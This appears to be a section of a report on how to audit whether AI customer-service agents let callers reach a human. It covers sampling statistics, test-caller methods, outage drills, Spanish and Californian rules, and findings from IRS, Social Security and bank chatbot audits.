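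The auditor spoke to only 400 people, so the 25% estimate has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 400), or about 2.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 20.8% to 29.2%, or roughly 16,600 to 23,400 people.

This interval doesn't account for the people who never answered the auditor's call. If the auditor had to try 800 people to reach 400, and half of those who didn't answer were still stuck, the true number would be 30,000. The survey can also overstate the problem. A customer who wanted a refund she wasn't owed may say nobody solved her problem, even though the agent gave her the right answer. The auditor should therefore check the case record as well as ask the customer.

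Organisations also define containment differently. The *Annual Report to Congress* from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office inside the US tax agency (the IRS), gives a containment rate of 2.98% for some of the agency's phone bots in fiscal year 2025. But on the agency's main phone lines, 34.3 million of the 69.7 million callers who dealt with a bot moved on to an employee, so about half did not. The two figures cover different sets of bots, and neither measures how many callers got what they needed.

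### What to measure

An auditor needs several measures, because each of them can look good while the others are bad.

| Measure | What it counts | How to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Exit success rate | Share of requests for a person that lead to a queue or an appointment | Test callers, and a sample of transcripts read for requests the agent missed |
| Time to a human | Time from the first request until a person replies | Phone and chat logs, including the wait for a callback |
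| Abandonment rate | Share of people who ask for a person but never reach one | Logs, including failed and cancelled callbacks |
| Repeat contacts | Share of people who return with the same problem within two weeks | Account and phone numbers matched across phone, chat, email and counter |
| Handoffs resolved | Share of handoffs that solved the problem | Follow-up calls and a check of the case record |

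The repeat-contact rate is the easiest measure to misread because it falls both when an agent improves and when people give up on it, as Gartner's survey suggests many do. A low rate is a good sign only if the abandonment rate is also low.

An audit of the IRS's live chat shows how much definitions matter. Taxpayers who owe money or have missed a return can use a chatbot and then ask for an employee, who closes the chat with a code. The code "resolved or deflected" covers both people whose question the employee answered and those sent to another part of the IRS. The agency also did not count people who quit before an employee joined.

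The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, included abandoned chats when it calculated how often employees resolved them. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) reports that employees resolved only 46% of 635,684 chats from 2023 and 2024. Excluding the 136,838 abandoned chats would have raised the figure to 58%. These counts are rough, because the data contained more codes than chats. The system also showed one employee handling 603 chats at once, although it allowed only three.

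An auditor should calculate every measure separately for different groups of users. A general sample is usually too small for that. If 3% of users have a speech impairment, a sample of 400 includes about 12 of them. If six of the 12 are still stuck, the true share could be from about 21% to 79%. If 50 out of 100 people from that group are stuck, the range narrows to roughly 40% to 60%. Few organisations record who stutters, and many people wouldn't want them to, so the auditor may have to ask for volunteers or recruit through disability organisations.

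### Finding people who gave up

Most surveys miss people who gave up because the questions usually come at the end of a successful call. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, a published exchange with the IRS, suggests asking callers at the start whether they will take a survey and how to reach them, so that someone whose call drops can still reply. The IRS says it would have to listen to the recording to tell whether the caller, the employee or a fault ended a call. It has not adopted the Service's recommendation to track these causes.

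Cases that people raise but never finish may also show that the fallback is failing. Rosa's city has a record of her enquiry about rent but no claim. Its housing office could list everyone who mentioned a lost job or unpaid rent and did not claim within two weeks, then ring a sample of them while they still had time to claim. A bank could do the same with customers who reported a theft but never completed a dispute.

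When all of Social Security's phone queues are full, callers can't join one and instead hear a message telling them to call back later. The SSA Office of the Inspector General reports an average rate of 29.4% for these messages in March 2025, compared with about 6% for the whole fiscal year. A phone system can log these callers' numbers and check whether they got through later.

A service can also measure the harm without finding each person who gave up. It sends a randomly chosen 1% of callers straight to an employee, then checks two months later what share of each group receives the benefit. If the share is 70% among callers sent to staff and 64% among the rest, including those who hung up on the agent, then the agent is keeping some people from getting the benefit. About 500 callers sent to staff would usually be enough to detect a gap that large. The comparison still misses people who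 never called, so the auditor should also ask advice centres and libraries whom they are helping.

### Calling as a customer

In a test-caller audit, people pose as customers and record what happens. The auditor should decide what counts as a pass before the calls begin. At a bank, a call might pass if the caller has to ask for a person no more than twice, a person with the caller's record answers within the promised time, and that person either settles the matter or hands it to someone who does. The bank's records should show the result a week later. Scoring each part separately shows the bank what to fix.

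The auditor then writes the scripts. Some should cover routine requests, such as a change of address, that a good agent ought to finish itself. Others should cover cases it ought to hand over without being asked, such as a theft, a death in the family or a claim due tomorrow. In a few scripts, the caller should mention the important fact only in passing, as the woman with the dialysis machine might. Callers should also ask for a person in different ways, such as saying "representative", saying "this isn't working", or staying silent and pressing zero.

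Real complaints are a good source of test scripts. Inside Retail's *Online CX Index special edition* (2026), based on mystery shopping in New Zealand, recommends testing chatbots with spelling mistakes, awkward questions and questions about the day's promotions. Its shoppers were especially frustrated by bots that required an email address before helping.

Next the auditor recruits callers who have the accents and speech impairments being tested, since synthetic voices can be easier for the system to recognise. The auditor pairs each one with a caller who has neither. Both callers try the same script three times on different days, which helps to distinguish persistent failure from a bad line.

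The callers also need accounts. A company can create test accounts with realistic orders, debts and names, including names whose parts its agent might put in the wrong order when searching. An outside auditor can recruit real customers instead. DIGIT, a technology news site, describes a 2026 benchmark based on observing verified bank customers as they used the chatbots in their own banking apps.

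Test calls should cover the opening rush, the last half hour of the day and the weekend, and should continue through the year. The IRS's "level of service", roughly the share of callers who reach an employee when they want one, was 92% on its main lines in January 2024 and 48% in June, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2025). An audit in January alone would have greatly overstated callers' chances of reaching an employee in June.

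Test calls take staff away from real customers. Three hundred ten-minute calls use 50 hours of employees' time, so an auditor shouldn't concentrate them on one service at its busiest time, such as a doctor's surgery at eight in the morning.

### How many calls are enough

Even if 300 test callers all reach a person, the fallback could still fail about 1% of the time. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. For a 1% failure rate and 300 tests, that is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At a company where 20,000 people a month ask for a person, a 1% failure rate means 200 of them can't reach one. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests with no failures.

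The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If 30 people make ten calls each, a system that always fails the same people will fail all ten of a person's calls or none of them. The 300 calls then count as only 30 independent tests, so the limit for persistent failure is about 10%, not 1%.

It therefore makes sense to recruit people from the groups most at risk. A random sample of 300 callers might include only one or two people with dysarthria. If the exit fails one in ten people with dysarthria, testing it with 29 people who have the condition gives a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Measuring a gap between groups takes far more people. An auditor needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that an exit works for 90% of one group but only 80% of the other.

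### Testers, simulated callers and records

Simulated callers are much cheaper than human ones. A company can run 3,000 simulated calls overnight and repeat them whenever it changes the agent's model or instructions. These calls are good at finding faults such as an exit phrase that no longer works. Passing is weaker evidence that the fallback works for real callers, since simulated patients did much better than real people in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues.

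Logs and recordings have the advantage of covering real customers. TIGTA's inspectors often use recordings. They listened to 831 calls from five IRS lines after complaints that employees had been unprofessional or had cut callers off (TIGTA, 2025). For *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), they listened to 200 calls and concluded that about a quarter of callers to two lines got poor service, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*. A language model could now read every transcript, with people checking a sample of its judgements.

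A review of call recordings can't detect unanswered calls, because they leave no recording, but a few hours of phoning can. In 2024, inspectors called all 76 local offices of the Taxpayer Advocate Service, which helps taxpayers in financial hardship, and somebody answered at only two. Government Executive's *IRS program to assist poor taxpayers rarely picks up the phone* (2024) adds that the inspectors couldn't leave a message at 16 offices because the voicemail was full.

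A sensible audit uses simulated callers after every update, human testers a few times a year, and a monthly sample of real contacts followed up by phone.

### What published audits have found

In the most useful recent test of chatbots, reported in the Lending Standards Board's *Customer outcomes in digital communication journeys* (2025), 190 mystery shoppers contacted ten banks and lenders by webchat with questions about their accounts or money worries. The Board, an independent British standards body, compared the shoppers' ratings of chatbots with their ratings of human staff on live chat.

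| Share of shoppers who felt that | Chatbot | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Their circumstances were understood | 65% | 74% |
| Signs of financial difficulty were picked up | 57% | 73% |
| Signs of vulnerability were picked up | 31% | 50% |
| They could be confident about the next steps | 54% | 82% |

Staff did better on every measure, though they too missed half the signs of vulnerability. One shopper mentioned an operation, and the chatbot didn't ask about it. Another had to rephrase the question or choose from a list eight times before the chatbot offered a person. When one customer wrote that he had lost his job and might miss a payment, the chatbot suggested trying key words such as "make a payment".

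The Board did not assign shoppers at random to a chatbot or a person, so differences in their problems may explain part of the gap. Many of the chatbots relied on fixed menus, and a current AI agent would probably understand the man who had lost his job. The shoppers were also unusually comfortable with technology. Seven in ten rated their confidence ten out of ten, and nobody rated it below five, so the results may understate the difficulties of less confident customers.

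In a simpler test, reported in *The hard-to-reach businesses frustrating Australians*, staff at the Australian consumer organisation Choice posed as customers of seven companies that its supporters had called hard to contact, and timed how long it took to get a relevant reply. Two phone companies, Telstra and Optus, connected them to a person in about a minute, a much better result than the complaints suggested. Ticketek's phone line cut them off in under a minute, several times. On the live chat of a courier company, Couriers Please, they reached a person only by choosing the option to give feedback, and later found that typing "Can I speak to a person?" also worked. Choice stopped timing at the first relevant reply, so its times don't show whether anyone could have solved a real problem.

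Entermind, a consultancy, tested 24 Malaysian chatbots with 26 pass-or-fail checks on comprehension, access and safeguards, and concluded that most fell short of users' expectations (The Star, *Study highlights shortcomings in M’sian chatbots*, 2026). Pass-or-fail checks are easy to repeat, but a company that knows the list can fix those 26 items without improving much else.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration tested the IRS's collection chatbot, which uses prepared answers, not generative AI. Inspectors followed 206 paths through its menus and judged 29 of the responses inadequate, some because of broken links. They also typed in 53 terms, and 44 got no useful answer. A few produced lines of computer code. The Spanish version had no search box. The IRS agreed to all nine recommendations and says it has fixed the links and the weak answers.

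Neither TIGTA's audit nor the audit of Social Security's phone line tested a phone bot by calling it. TIGTA left out the IRS's voice bots, and the Social Security inspectors checked the agency's figures but did not audit its new phone platform. The Social Security Administration's press release, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), presented the inspectors' report as good news, while Nextgov reported that waits were longer than the published metrics. Both were right, because the published figures leave out the wait for a callback.

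User ratings fill some of the gap. The Taxpayer Advocate Service reports that from January to August 2025, 80% of the people who answered the IRS's chatbot survey said the chatbot had not helped, and 49% said the same of the phone bot that tracks refunds, though annoyed users may be more likely to answer. The collection chatbot thanks users for feedback that will "help improve our service", but officials told TIGTA that nobody collects or reads it.

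### A drill with the agent switched off

An audit should also test what happens when the agent stops working, because outages are common enough to plan for. *Disruptions in Telephone Services Limited the Social Security Administration's Ability to Respond* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2023) counted more than 40 disruptions to the agency's phones between May 2021 and December 2022, about two a month, and some took down automated services.

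The first drill can be short. At the service described earlier, where the agent handles 240 of the 300 calls an hour, switching the agent off for ten minutes leaves about 38 people waiting. When it returns, it can handle around 30 of them, and the staff need about 40 minutes to clear the rest. A manager should choose a quiet hour, tell callers what is happening, and be ready to switch the agent back on if urgent cases pile up.

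During those ten minutes, the auditor checks that the number still rings, that employees can sign in and see case records, and that the recorded message or basic form captures each person's name, number and deadline. Afterwards, someone has to call back everyone on the list, and the drill passes only if they all get an answer in time.

Later drills can cover harder failures. In one, the company cuts off the supplier that runs both the agent and the employees' phones. In another, the agent keeps talking but its tools stop working, so it can't change a booking or start a transfer. Real callers could hang up believing the agent has done what they asked, so the company should run that drill only with test callers.

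### Checking the Spanish and Californian standards

Spain's law requires large companies to deal with 95% of requests for a person in under three minutes, and most of these companies must have an outside auditor check their figures. The auditor should start from the raw call records and calculate the result under both readings of the law's phrase "on average". The auditor also needs to find requests that the AI agent missed, which is harder.

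An electricity company might log 10,000 requests for a person in a year and answer 9,550 of them in time, or 95.5%. Another 40,000 calls end with the agent. The auditor listens to 400 of those and finds five in which the caller asked for a person and the agent didn't recognise the request. That suggests about 500 missed requests across all 40,000 calls, which would lower the company's rate to 91% (9,550 out of 10,500). Five cases give only a rough estimate, but the rate would be below 95% even at the low end of the 95% confidence interval, about 160 missed requests.

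If the law's 5% margin for measurement errors is relative, an auditor could still accept the company's figure of 95.5% when the true figure is 91%. Auditors should therefore publish their own estimate next to the company's.

California's law doesn't require audits, so from January 2027 prosecutors or consumer groups will have to collect the evidence themselves. Their testers need accounts with a California address. They should record when they asked for a person and whether the company offered an appointment, then accept any appointment and see whether someone calls.

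Under a "good faith" standard, a pattern of long waits is much harder to excuse than a single one, which proves little. With the earlier team of twelve, about two callers in 100 would wait more than 15 minutes. If 30 of 100 testers waited that long and none got an appointment, bad luck would be a poor explanation, and prosecutors would have good reason to ask for the company's staffing forecasts.

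### Good figures and bad service

A company can meet either standard and still fail its customers. An employee can answer within two minutes but have no power to issue refunds. A system can play a "please call later" message before the caller can ask for a person, so the company never records a request. A company can also offer appointments only when most people are at work.

Overall service figures can look good while one phone line performs badly, even if nobody cheats. For the 2024 tax season, the IRS reported a level of service of 88% and an average wait of three minutes. Accounting Today's *IRS inaccurately reported short wait times* explains that these figures covered only 33 phone lines, which handled about two-thirds of the calls that employees answered. On the line for people whose refunds the IRS had frozen over suspected identity theft, the level of service that season was as low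 as 17%.

Reaching the target also drew staff away from other work. During the 2025 season the IRS had about 2.6 million unprocessed amended returns and nearly 750,000 unresolved letters, and taxpayers who get no reply to a letter tend to call. Yet employees assigned to the main phone lines spent about 1.3 million hours that year waiting for calls. Keeping queues short requires some idle time, but the agency's systems don't let those employees work on letters while they wait. Erin Collins, who heads the Taxpayer Advocate Service, wrote that the measure was making the IRS "prioritize the wrong work", according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS should be more transparent when communicating phone service metrics, report says*. TIGTA separately urged the IRS to be more transparent about its phone figures. The IRS disagreed with the recommendations and said it already publishes the broader figures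 in its annual data book.

The IRS replaced the measure in January 2026 with one that also counts live chats. It planned to add another by October that includes paper cases, so moving staff from letters to phones would no longer improve its score so easily. The Taxpayer Advocate Service welcomed the plan but said the new measure must also show whether the taxpayer's problem was solved. Otherwise, the IRS will still count it as a success when an employee answers at once but can't help.
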